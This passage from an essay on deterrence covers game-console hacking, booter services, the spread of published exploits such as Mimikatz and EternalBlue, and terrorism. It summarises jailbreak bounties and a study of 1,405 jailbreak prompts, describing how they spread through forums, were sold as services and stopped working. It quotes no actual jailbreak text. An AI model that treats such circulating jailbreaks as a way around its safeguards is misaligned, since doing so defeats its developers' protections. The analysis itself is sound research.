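A contest also diverts different people depending on what it rewards. Willison was disappointed that the first contest asked only for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Someone with such a method could still have won applause by posting it online. Pay may even put off hackers who look down on company money.

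Anthropic later ran an invitation-only bounty, which it replaced on 22 May 2025 with one covering its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says that anyone could apply for an invitation. The company also asked people to report universal jailbreaks they had seen on social media or forums that could draw out information about biological threats. These reports give it a chance to fix a jailbreak even when the person who found it wanted an audience more than a bounty. But a programme that picks its testers will mostly suit people with a record of finding flaws, and a bored beginner is likely to try the ordinary chatbot instead.

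### Giving people permission

Permission can also divert curious people, even without a prize. Some game console owners want to run programs they wrote, and others want to play pirated games. If the manufacturer forbids both, the two groups have to break the same protection, and the pirates benefit from whatever the hobbyists discover.

Sony let owners of the original PlayStation 3, released in 2006, install Linux. It left this feature out of a new model in 2009 and removed it from older consoles with a software update in April 2010. By the end of that year, attackers had broken the console's protection and could run any software they liked on it. The hacking group fail0verflow, which presented some of this work at a conference in Berlin that December, argued that the console had gone unbroken for so long because skilled hobbyists could already run Linux on it and had no reason to attack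 it.

The timing fits this argument only loosely. In January 2010, before Sony removed Linux from consoles people already owned, the American hacker George Hotz announced that he had used Linux to get past part of the console's protection, so allowing Linux had given him a way in. Microsoft has let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode since 2016, and that console resisted attack for years. But its hardware was also much better protected, so it is hard to say how much the permission contributed.

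The argument, if right, applies to people who want what the chatbot refuses to provide. The novelist in Grosse and Ebert's survey would have had no reason to try a jailbreak if the chatbot had helped with the book. Fewer mistaken refusals might therefore mean that fewer people learn how to get around them. Granting more requests would do little to divert people who enjoy overcoming refusals, because a chatbot that readily answers gives them no challenge.

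### Warning people who think it is legal

Some people break the rules partly because they don't take them seriously. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or website with traffic until it stops responding. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month and takes no skill to use. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and many wrongly believe that this is legal. They care more about the result than the technical challenge, but police treat buying an attack as a first step into more serious computer crime.

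From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) compared attacks on British and American targets, since a large share of attacks hit victims in the attacker's own country. During 2017, attacks on the UK had been growing about 60 percent as fast as attacks on the US, after adjusting for the difference in totals. While the adverts ran, growth in attacks on the US sped up by more than a quarter, and attacks on the UK stopped growing. Growth in the UK resumed a couple of months after the campaign ended.

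Collier and colleagues also looked for periods when attacks worldwide fell well below the number they expected from the season and the long-term trend. They found five, and each began close to a widely reported event.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
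| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The table probably overstates the effect of sentences. Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then matched them to events, so the table leaves out sentences that had no visible effect, such as the 24 months a British court gave the operator of Titaniumstresser in April 2017. Other things were also disrupting the market around the time of the Mirai sentence. Collier and colleagues conclude that sentences had no consistent effect. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, so the takedown seems to have provoked some people.

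The adverts also cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked mainly on newcomers, by contradicting a popular belief that booters are harmless and effectively legal. If they are right, the adverts raised the expected penalty, r·S, and also made some people see buying from a booter as a crime for the first time.

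Later campaigns did not repeat the British result. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied seven of them in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, with similar countries without adverts as a comparison. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal but rose by 30 percent during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five had no clear effect.

Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest several explanations. British police had also been visiting suspected offenders at home and running workshops, so the adverts may have been credited with the effect of the visits. The British adverts all stressed the law, while some of the later ones appealed to fellow gamers on the grounds that attacks spoil the game for everyone. The original finding may also have been weaker than it looked, because it came from one campaign in one country. In addition, police can show adverts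 only to people in their own country, and in one booter's records, about half of the attacks on Dutch targets came from elsewhere.

In December 2022 police in several countries seized 49 domains, which took about half of all working booters offline, and bought more search adverts. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose targets, found that attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent but were back to normal within about six weeks. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. Their new addresses drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones, so many customers must have given up or gone to a competitor. When police seized another 13 domains in May 2023, the number of attacks hardly changed.

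### Making it boring

Small inconveniences can put off casual customers too. After PayPal began closing booters' accounts, only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid through it switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others may have found a different booter that still took PayPal, but evidently most did not want the service enough to learn a new way to pay.

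The people who run booters have to put up with much more. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people involved in running them and on posts from hacking forums and chat channels. Much of the work was renting and moving servers, scanning for misconfigured computers to use in attacks, and answering customers who couldn't get the service to work. It taught them few new skills and earned little respect from other hackers, who noticed it only when something broke.

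Some operators didn't mind the work at first, because they could earn money while smoking marijuana and playing games. But one former operator lost all motivation after almost a year and complained that the work "wasn't challenging enough at all". Another person got bored and deleted their network of hijacked devices. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a blog post about the research, says that people are far more likely to leave this kind of crime through burnout than through the courts. This is a judgement based on interviews and forum posts, because nobody has counted the people who leave.

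Unlike a clever new lock, boredom lowers E while raising C, and overcoming it earns no admiration. Having to find a new hosting company for the fourth time in a month adds no excitement, whereas some criminologists cited in the same study think arrests can even attract offenders because the risk is exciting.

Police already impose some of this tedium when they seize a website and its owner has to set it up again. After the 2022 seizures, online discussions suggested that repeated disruption had persuaded some operators to leave the market. Most of the others had an income to protect and rebuilt their sites, but a hobbyist who quit would lose only a pastime.

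## How published exploits reach malicious users

A hobbyist who breaks a system for fun and posts the method online, perhaps hoping for applause, saves everyone else the work. A thief who would never have spent a thousand hours on the problem can then copy the method in an afternoon. A system's security against thieves therefore depends partly on how much effort people with other motives will put into breaking it.

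### The cheaper of two costs

In the decision rule, C is the money and time an attack takes. An attacker who needs an exploit can pay for a new one, in cash or labour, or can find a published one and adapt it. If both work equally well, the attacker will choose the cheaper:

C = min(C_new, C_reuse)

Until somebody publishes an exploit, reuse is impossible and C equals C_new. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) put the price of a newly discovered flaw at between $5,000 and $500,000.

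Suppose a new exploit for some program costs $100,000 and a thief could earn only $60,000 with it, so the thief leaves the program alone. A hobbyist who values an hour at $10 then spends 1,000 hours developing an exploit and gets $15 of enjoyment from each hour. The enjoyment is worth $5,000 more to the hobbyist than the time, and the hobbyist posts the exploit. Adapting it costs the thief $3,000, so the attack now makes a profit of $57,000.

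The program's developer responds by making the next version twice as hard to break. A new exploit now costs $200,000 or takes the hobbyist 2,000 hours. If the hobbyist finds the extra thousand hours as absorbing as the first, he or she publishes again and the thief still pays $3,000. The extra protection stops the thief only if the hobbyist and everyone else who would have published an exploit give up.

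Patches reduce what a thief can earn from a published exploit. If 90 percent of the program's users have installed the patch by the time the thief is ready, the thief's revenue falls to $6,000 and the profit to $3,000. At 95 percent, the thief only breaks even.

People who find flaws for money have good reason not to publish them. Bilge and Dumitras note that the price of an exploit depends partly on how long the flaw stays secret. Freely published exploits must therefore come mostly from people who want something other than money, such as recognition or better security, and from thieves and leakers.

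### A French programmer's demonstration

The French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz in 2007 as a demonstration, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz*. The program collects the passwords of people logged in to a Windows computer, which can help an intruder who controls one machine reach others on the same network. SecurityWeek's *The 'Katz' Out of the Bag* reports that Delpy went to Moscow in 2011 to present an early version and found a stranger in his hotel room, typing on his laptop. Delpy released the program because he thought defenders should understand it.

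CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*, a joint report by security agencies in five countries, describes a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, in which attackers used Mimikatz to get administrators' passwords. DigiNotar lost its customers' trust so quickly that it filed for bankruptcy within a month.

Other programmers then built Mimikatz into Metasploit and PowerShell Empire, toolkits for people who test network security. An attacker with one of these toolkits did not have to find Mimikatz or work out how to combine it with other programs. The five agencies saw both organised criminals and state-sponsored groups using Mimikatz. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hackers' methods, lists users including APT28, a unit of Russian military intelligence, and the extortion gangs LAPSUS$ and Medusa.

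Delpy has kept Mimikatz working on new versions of Windows, according to Malpedia's *MimiKatz*. His updates help legitimate testers, but they also mean criminals don't have to maintain the program themselves.

### A stolen government exploit

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used the Windows exploit EternalBlue in secret for five years, according to International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April.

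The NSA had already packaged the leaked exploits for use. Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (2018), in *EternalBlue*, describe a toolkit of 30 exploits and seven other tools, all run from one interface. Within weeks of the leak, attackers had infected more than 400,000 computers with one of the tools, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself, appeared on 12 May 2017. It used EternalBlue to reach more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, including those of hospitals and telephone companies. Part of its code probably came from people trying to help defenders. According to a 2018 US Justice Department complaint, an analyst at the security company RiskSense blogged about the exploit in April 2017. On 9 May, RiskSense released a rebuilt version so that testers could check their clients' computers.

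emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), a blog post about the case, quotes the complaint as saying that the attackers packaged the researchers' code into WannaCry. Someone using a North Korean internet address had visited the analyst's blog on five days between 23 April and 12 May. The blogger doubts that North Korea was responsible, partly because the FBI's account leaves out an offer by the Shadow Brokers to auction the files in January. Whoever it was could have adapted the leaked original instead, so RiskSense may have saved the attackers some work without making the attack possible.

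NotPetya followed later in 2017. It combined EternalBlue, a stolen government exploit, with Mimikatz, which a programmer had written as a demonstration. American prosecutors blamed six Russian military intelligence officers, whose malware cost just three victims nearly $1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reports estimates that NotPetya cost up to $10 billion worldwide. Kulkarni and colleagues also found the leaked tools in several cryptojacking campaigns, which probably earned too little to justify paying for an exploit of this quality.

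### What happens after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras tried to measure how much attacks increase once a flaw becomes public, using records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software between 2008 and 2011. They matched malicious files to known flaws, checked when each file first appeared, and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

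After disclosure, attacks increased by as much as 100,000-fold. The number of different malicious files using the flaws also rose sharply. Some were probably repackaged copies of the same exploit, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain so large an increase. They thought it more likely that other attackers were reusing exploits that had already worked.

Security companies also know what to look for after disclosure, so part of the rise may come from detecting attacks that they would previously have missed. The study also measures the effect of disclosing a flaw rather than publishing a working exploit. An attacker who has only a description of the flaw still has to write the code.

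Most disclosed flaws are never known to be exploited. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites estimates that attackers exploit about 15 percent of them. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published in the same period, though attackers will exploit some of the others later.

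VulnCheck also recorded how long after publication the evidence appeared:

| First evidence of attacks | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

Attackers in the first group did not need the publication, because they or someone they dealt with already had an exploit. That group made up 29 percent of the total in 2025. The median time to the first evidence fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

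Other companies report much shorter times. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out. In 2018, the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of five days between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws, down from 8.5 days.

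These figures conflict less than they seem to. Google reports the average time from patch to exploitation, which can fall below zero if a few flaws were exploited long before they were patched. The government's list is selective and included only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy computers. VulnCheck's median includes flaws with no known attacks until years after publication.

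In one case in the Google data, attackers with different aims exploited the same flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. At least two groups did so before a patch existed, and three more did after the patches shipped in late July 2025. One of the groups used the flaws to install ransomware.

### Who passes jailbreaks around

Publishing a jailbreak can be as simple as pasting text into a forum. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They searched 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites that collect prompts.

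The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79 percent of which shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that most contributors were amateurs. But 28 accounts revised and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and moved quickly from older models to newer ones.

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 "communities" by similar wording. Most communities were small and short-lived. Those with fewer than nine prompts typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones came from an average of 24 accounts and seven sources and lasted an average of 208 days, perhaps because people copied the jailbreaks that worked.

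Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks. Some users had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so visitors no longer had to copy anything. Members of one Discord group asked one another not to spread their jailbreaks, to avoid attracting attention. Their jailbreaks took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

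It is much harder to tell who used the jailbreaks and for what. A public post shows who shared a prompt, but not whether a reader used it to commit fraud or write a horror story. Shen and colleagues cite research that found jailbreaks appearing increasingly often in underground services that exploit public models. Such a service fits the minimum-cost argument well. If a seller spends $1,000 a month finding jailbreaks that still work and has 100 customers, each customer can cover their share for $10 a month without understanding how the jailbreaks work.

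### The dispute over publishing

Security researchers have long argued about whether to publish what they find. Those in favour say that attackers may already know about a flaw, in which case secrecy protects only the attackers. Bilge and Dumitras's results support this argument. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been linked to such attacks.

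Publicity can also force a company to act. CISA credits the attacks that used Mimikatz with making organisations worldwide rethink their defences. Microsoft stopped Windows from keeping readable passwords in memory by default in Windows 8.1, and later added stronger protection to Windows 10. But Windows 8.1 came out in 2013, six years after Delpy wrote Mimikatz and two years after the DigiNotar break-in, so criminals had years to use the tool first.

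The main objection is that a patch protects only people who install it. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released its patch, when many computers were still vulnerable. Publishing may also reveal flaws that attackers would not have found themselves. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examines a rare private collection of exploits for undisclosed flaws. Motherboard reported its main finding under the headline *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. If that is generally true, a flaw that its finder keeps secret will often stay unknown to others.

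EternalBlue shows the weakness in relying on the difficulty of finding flaws to deter attackers, because the Shadow Brokers did not have to discover this one themselves. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compares the NSA's loss of the exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and argues that governments should report flaws to the companies whose products they affect instead of stockpiling them. The NSA had a reason to keep this one, which produced intelligence that a former official called "unreal". Neither side can easily estimate both the value of that intelligence and the damage done by WannaCry and NotPetya.

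A common compromise is to tell the company privately and publish after a deadline. Some security firms have paid up to $10,000 for flaws reported to them, and such programmes accounted for a tenth of disclosures between 2000 and 2007. A finder who only wants money can earn more from secret but legal buyers, who have paid as much as $500,000.

AI is straining this arrangement by finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic announced in 2026 that its model Claude had produced more than 23,000 findings. VulnCheck counted only 126 that had led to published entries in the standard catalogue of flaws, and more than 150 that had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline without an update.

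If AI also makes new exploits cheap, keeping flaws secret will protect people less. In the example above, a thief who could produce a new exploit for $2,000 would not need the hobbyist's, which costs $3,000 to adapt. There was little sign of this in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 1.3 percent of the flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. However, those flaws were reported by people who wanted them fixed, so the figure is weak evidence about the flaws attackers find for themselves.

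Shen and colleagues faced the same choice with jailbreaks. They warned OpenAI and four other organisations, only one of which had acknowledged the warning when they submitted their paper. They published their data anyway, arguing that it would help developers build stronger safeguards. Every one of these jailbreaks was already online, so the companies could hardly have kept them secret.

### When copying fails

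The developer of a hosted AI model can change it for every user at once, whereas Microsoft has to wait for people to install a patch. The earliest large family of jailbreaks stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had kept blocking its variants. After an update that November, about 71 percent of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. But repairs could be slow. One highly effective jailbreak had been online for more than 240 days, and modified copies of the best ones often still worked after the update.

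Nobody can repair an open-weight model in this way, because its users have their own copies. Some of these models need no jailbreak. Dolly, released in 2023, answered about 86 percent of the forbidden questions when Shen and colleagues asked them directly.

Widely used tools also become easy to recognise. Most up-to-date antivirus programs detect an unmodified copy of Mimikatz. Criminals have long used Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security, but it appeared in only 2 percent of the investigations in Google's data in 2025, down from more than a quarter in 2021. Attackers may have dropped it because defenders had learned to detect it, or because better tools had become available.

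Three of the Windows exploits in the Shadow Brokers' toolkit worked only on versions that Microsoft no longer supported. An exploit can also fail when it is used for a purpose its author did not intend. Shen and colleagues found that ChatGPT readily wrote a set of political campaign emails when asked directly. When they added a jailbreak written for sexual role-play, ChatGPT stayed in character and refused.

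Adapting a tool takes some skill, and attackers who lack it are easier to detect. In February 2018 a British energy company detected an intruder who had left PowerShell Empire on its default settings. Changing them would have made the intrusion harder to spot, but the intruder either didn't know that or didn't bother.

Attackers who get stuck can ask for help. In December 2015 a user of a public hacking forum asked for an exploit hidden in a document. Two weeks later he complained that his test emails kept going to spam and asked for a sample that didn't. The Justice Department linked the user's email accounts to the hackers it accuses of working for North Korea. It seems that even a government's hackers may look to hobbyists for what they cannot do themselves. Jihadist trainers have also begun passing on know-how about AI to their followers.

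## Whether terrorists can be deterred

Terrorists rarely make money from an attack, and some expect to die in it, so the costs that drove out software pirates and casual booter customers may have little effect on them. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the US government declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* (2005/06) divides the case for this view into three arguments and replies to each.

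### Irrational, willing to die and hard to find

Some sceptics think terrorists are too irrational to weigh costs against benefits. Others accept that terrorists can weigh them, but argue that people willing to die for a cause have nothing left to fear. A third argument is that a state cannot carry out its threats against a group that has no territory or capital city to strike, even if the group would fear retaliation.

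Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, illustrates the second argument with the Chechens who seized a Moscow theatre in 2002. They wore explosive belts, and their spokesperson told the hostages that the attackers were keener to die than the hostages were to live. Wilner also points out that a threat deters only if the other side expects to be left alone when it complies. The United States had vowed to crush al-Qaeda, so its leaders had little reason to think that giving up terrorism would save them.

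Trager and Zagorcheva think the easiest objection to answer is that terrorists are irrational. Terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that advance them. Suicide attacks, for example, spread because they had been effective at forcing concessions from democracies. Terrorists don't have to calculate perfectly to be deterred, but costs and benefits must have enough influence on their decisions. Some bombers may be irrational, but that matters less if the people who choose the targets are rational.

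Trager and Zagorcheva take extreme motivation more seriously, and define it as how far people value their political goals above things like life, liberty and property. Threatening the lives of highly motivated people may achieve nothing, but a state can threaten their goals instead. Most of the 42 foreign groups on the US terrorism list when they wrote cared mainly about a local conflict. Such a group might refuse to help al-Qaeda if refusing kept the United States out of that conflict. They recommend using this approach with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of the group's aims, and could withdraw those concessions if it worked with al-Qaeda.

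In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon, hoping to break the armed movement Hezbollah. About 400,000 people fled north, but Hezbollah kept firing rockets. The two sides then agreed that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and that Israel and its local ally would not attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah went on fighting in southern Lebanon, so the agreement deterred only one kind of violence. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that it had generally held, but Hezbollah and Israel went to war in July 2006, a few months after their article appeared.

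A state cannot strike such a bargain with a group whose aims are completely opposed to its own. For the United States, Trager and Zagorcheva put only parts of al-Qaeda in this category. A threat may persuade such a group to wait while it prepares a larger attack, so a pause in attacks can be a bad sign.

States often find terrorists who have no known address when they devote enough resources to the search. They can also harm a group's cause without finding its members, for instance by aiding the government it is fighting. A state that cannot pursue every group at once could threaten to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous, which would give each group a reason to be less violent than the others. These arguments show how deterrence could work, but they rest on too few cases to show how often it does.

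### Fear of failure

A person willing to die in a successful attack may still be unwilling to die, or go to prison, for nothing. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins made a similar point in a 2002 RAND study, although they thought deterrence was too limited a concept for fighting terrorism. According to *The (In-)Effectiveness of "Deterrence" as an Instrument Against Jihadist Terrorist Threats* (van Ginkel, 2015), they argued that even the most committed terrorists prefer to avoid high operational risks, including the risk that the plan will fail or that police will discover it early.

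In the decision rule, such people care more about p, the chance of success, than about the punishment. The hypothetical militant, for example, gave up when p was halved.

Van Ginkel is more sceptical about punishment. She sees no sign that the threat of prosecution deterred people from travelling to fight in Syria and Iraq, or from recruiting others. Someone who expects to reach paradise by dying may care little about a prison sentence, but could still care whether the attack succeeds.

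### Leaders, financiers, suppliers and attackers

A large attack needs leaders to choose the strategy, financiers to pay for it, and suppliers to provide weapons, documents or places to stay. These people often have something to lose, even if the attackers have accepted death.

Terrorist leaders have to keep an organisation going after each attack. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) lists popularity, religious and political legitimacy, unity and a safe haven among the things violent groups value. A state can threaten these even when it can't threaten the leaders' lives.

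Financiers are sometimes less fanatical than the attackers they fund, and may have property and a social position to protect. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that investigators focus on the money after a major attack, because punishing one financier may deter others. The same reasoning applies to suppliers who sell to terrorist groups for profit. Van Ginkel expects the threat of prosecution to deter internet companies from spreading jihadist material. Like the banks that dropped software pirates, these companies have a legitimate business to protect.

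Whether a penalty deters someone depends on how far the attack has progressed as well as on their role in it. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with an 80 percent chance of going to plan, and success is worth 100 units to the organiser. At the beginning, the chance of completing all five stages is about 33 percent, so the attack has an expected value of about 33. With one stage left, the expected value is 80. An expected penalty of 50 would therefore deter the organiser at the beginning but not at the end. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend punishing people for early preparations for this reason, but these are also the hardest to detect, since arranging visas and flight lessons can look innocent. If success were worth 1,000 units, an expected penalty of 50 would not deter the organiser at any stage.

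### Terrorist hijackers and other hijackers

Aircraft hijacking allows a more direct comparison of motives, because people with different aims committed the same crime. For *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected records of 1,101 attempts between 1931 and 2003 and analysed 826 that took place before 1986, for which they had more detail. Many of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. Others wanted money. The man known as D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 in November 1971 and escaped by parachute. Dugan and colleagues classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers used force or threats to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal.

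Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and the United States ordered tighter screening of passengers and baggage in January 1972. In January and February 1973, American airports installed metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. Dugan and colleagues had to treat the 1973 measures as one policy because they came so close together.

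Their model estimates the hazard, the rate at which new attempts occur, from the number of days between attempts. It controls for the long-term trend, the hijackers' purpose and recent successes, among other things. A policy with a coefficient of β multiplies the hazard by e^β, so the coefficient of −0.996 for the effect of the 1973 measures on non-terrorist hijackings means the hazard fell by 63 percent. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

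| Policy | Change in hazard, terrorist hijackings | Change in hazard, other hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba makes hijacking a crime, 1970 | +119% | −13% |
| Tighter screening, 1972 | −64% | −2% |
| Metal detectors, police and US–Cuba agreement, 1973 | −47% | −63% |

Only the 63 percent fall is statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies reduced ordinary hijackings but had no significant effect on terrorist ones. This falls well short of showing that terrorists ignored the policies, because the terrorist estimates rest on only 123 cases, compared with 700 for the others. For the 1973 measures, the 95 percent confidence interval for terrorists runs from a 76 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. If those measures had worked equally well on both groups, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one in the table about 43 percent of the time. Dugan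 and colleagues also describe the evidence for this difference as weak.

The gap may also have more to do with where the hijackings took place than with motive. Only five terrorist hijackings in the analysis of successful attempts began in the United States, and other countries adopted metal detectors more gradually. The 1973 measures cut the hazard by 80 percent for flights leaving the United States and by 48 percent for flights leaving other countries, almost the same as the 47 percent for terrorists.

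The evidence on punishment is harder to use. After Cuba made hijacking a crime, the hazard of attempts to divert flights there fell by 34 percent. But the law also took away a refuge, so some hijackers may have stopped because they had nowhere to go. The case is also a poor test of whether punishment deters terrorists, because many of them had no interest in Cuba.

Hijackers who were not terrorists seem to have responded to rewards too. A run of successful hijackings made further attempts by this group more likely, but Dugan and colleagues found no such effect among terrorists. They used the US aviation authority's definition of success, which requires hijackers to reach their destination without being killed or arrested on landing, so the September 11 hijackings would count as failures. The main analysis ends 16 years before those attacks and provides little evidence about hijackers who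 intend to die.

### From hijacking to kidnapping

Terrorists who give up hijacking can use another tactic. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled several types of attack together to see whether a policy that reduced one type increased another. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but assassinations, kidnappings and sieges with hostages increased.

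The detectors had looked more successful when researchers counted only hijackings. Dugan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by the economist William Landes that, without mandatory screening and the higher chance of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

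A later review combined the results of several such analyses. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, the review found that airport security was associated with about 6.8 additional attacks of other kinds per time period. It found no statistically significant effect on hijackings and other attacks combined. Security may still have modestly reduced attacks overall, but these results don't justify counting every prevented hijacking as a prevented attack.

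Displacement on this scale is also evidence that terrorists weigh costs, because people who ignored them would have kept trying to hijack aircraft. Terrorists seem to have compared tactics much as the card fraudsters did when chips made counterfeiting harder. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared metal detectors with spending on embassy security, tougher American laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and found that the detectors were the most successful. In a companion article, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) found that international agreements had no discernible effect. They partly attribute this to governments' incentives to break their promises to cooperate.

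Diverting terrorists to a less attractive target can still be worthwhile. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that terrorists would be more motivated if they could easily reach the targets they value most. They note that al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less well protected than American buildings in the Middle East. But those bombings killed more than 200 people, so diverting an attack does not necessarily reduce deaths. NSF, the American science funding agency, reports that Sandler similarly found that when governments fortified buildings, terrorists attacked people instead, which caused more casualties even if there were fewer recorded incidents.

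### Northern Ireland and the backlash

Punishment can also turn more people against the government that imposes it. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six measures that Britain took against republican violence between 1969 and 1992. Like the hijacking study, it estimated how each measure changed the rate of new attacks. Korte's related thesis, *Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive?*, covers 3,328 attacks by Northern Irish groups over the same period.

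The risk of attacks rose after three of the six measures, fell after one and showed no clear change after the other two. An earlier conference paper, which Insurance Journal reported, had counted three increases among five measures. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance identifies the measures followed by an increase as:

- internment, the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects
- a policy of treating jailed terrorists as criminals instead of political prisoners and making the local police responsible for security
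- the killing of three Irish Republican Army (IRA) members in Gibraltar

Internment began on 9 August 1971. Irish Echo's *Internment and its calamitous fallout* gives 31 deaths in the conflict that year before internment and 185 from then to the end of December, an increase from about four a month to 39. Another 495 people died in 1972. These figures don't separate republican attacks from other killings, and violence was already serious enough for the government to try internment. The statistical study is stronger evidence because it looked specifically at republican attacks, but it can't rule out the effects of other events at the same time.

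The usual explanation for a backlash is that harsh action makes a government seem less legitimate. People who were neutral may then shelter, fund or join attackers. Van Ginkel describes a similar reaction to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, which reportedly strengthened support for the people they targeted and radicalised some of their neighbours.

Punishment can deter some people while driving others to attack. Suppose a crackdown persuades 30 of 100 active militants to stop but leads 50 new people to join. The group grows to 120. Some terrorists may therefore want the government to overreact. For them, retaliation is part of V, the value of a successful attack, instead of a cost.

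Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, was the only British measure in the study that was followed by a significant fall in attacks. The study interprets this as support for deterrence, but it can't distinguish between attackers who held back because they expected to fail (deterrence by denial) and attackers who were no longer able to attack.

### When a failed attack still helps

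Denial also has a weakness, because a failed attack can still help the group behind it. START's *Cultivating doubt as to whether, even if operationally successful, the ultimate goals* (2012), an evidence review by a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, discusses a later article by Wilner on tactical and strategic denial. Tactical denial makes a particular attack less likely to succeed, for instance by strengthening a cockpit door. Strategic denial makes even successful attacks less likely to advance the group's goals.

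Wilner observed that much stronger defences at airports and embassies had not stopped al-Qaeda from trying to attack them. Even a failed attempt brings publicity that the group may be able to use. In an earlier paper, he mentioned the man who tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001, after airport security had been tightened. In 2006 another group planned to attack airliners with liquid explosives. Security measures may have helped prevent both attacks without making terrorists lose interest in aircraft.

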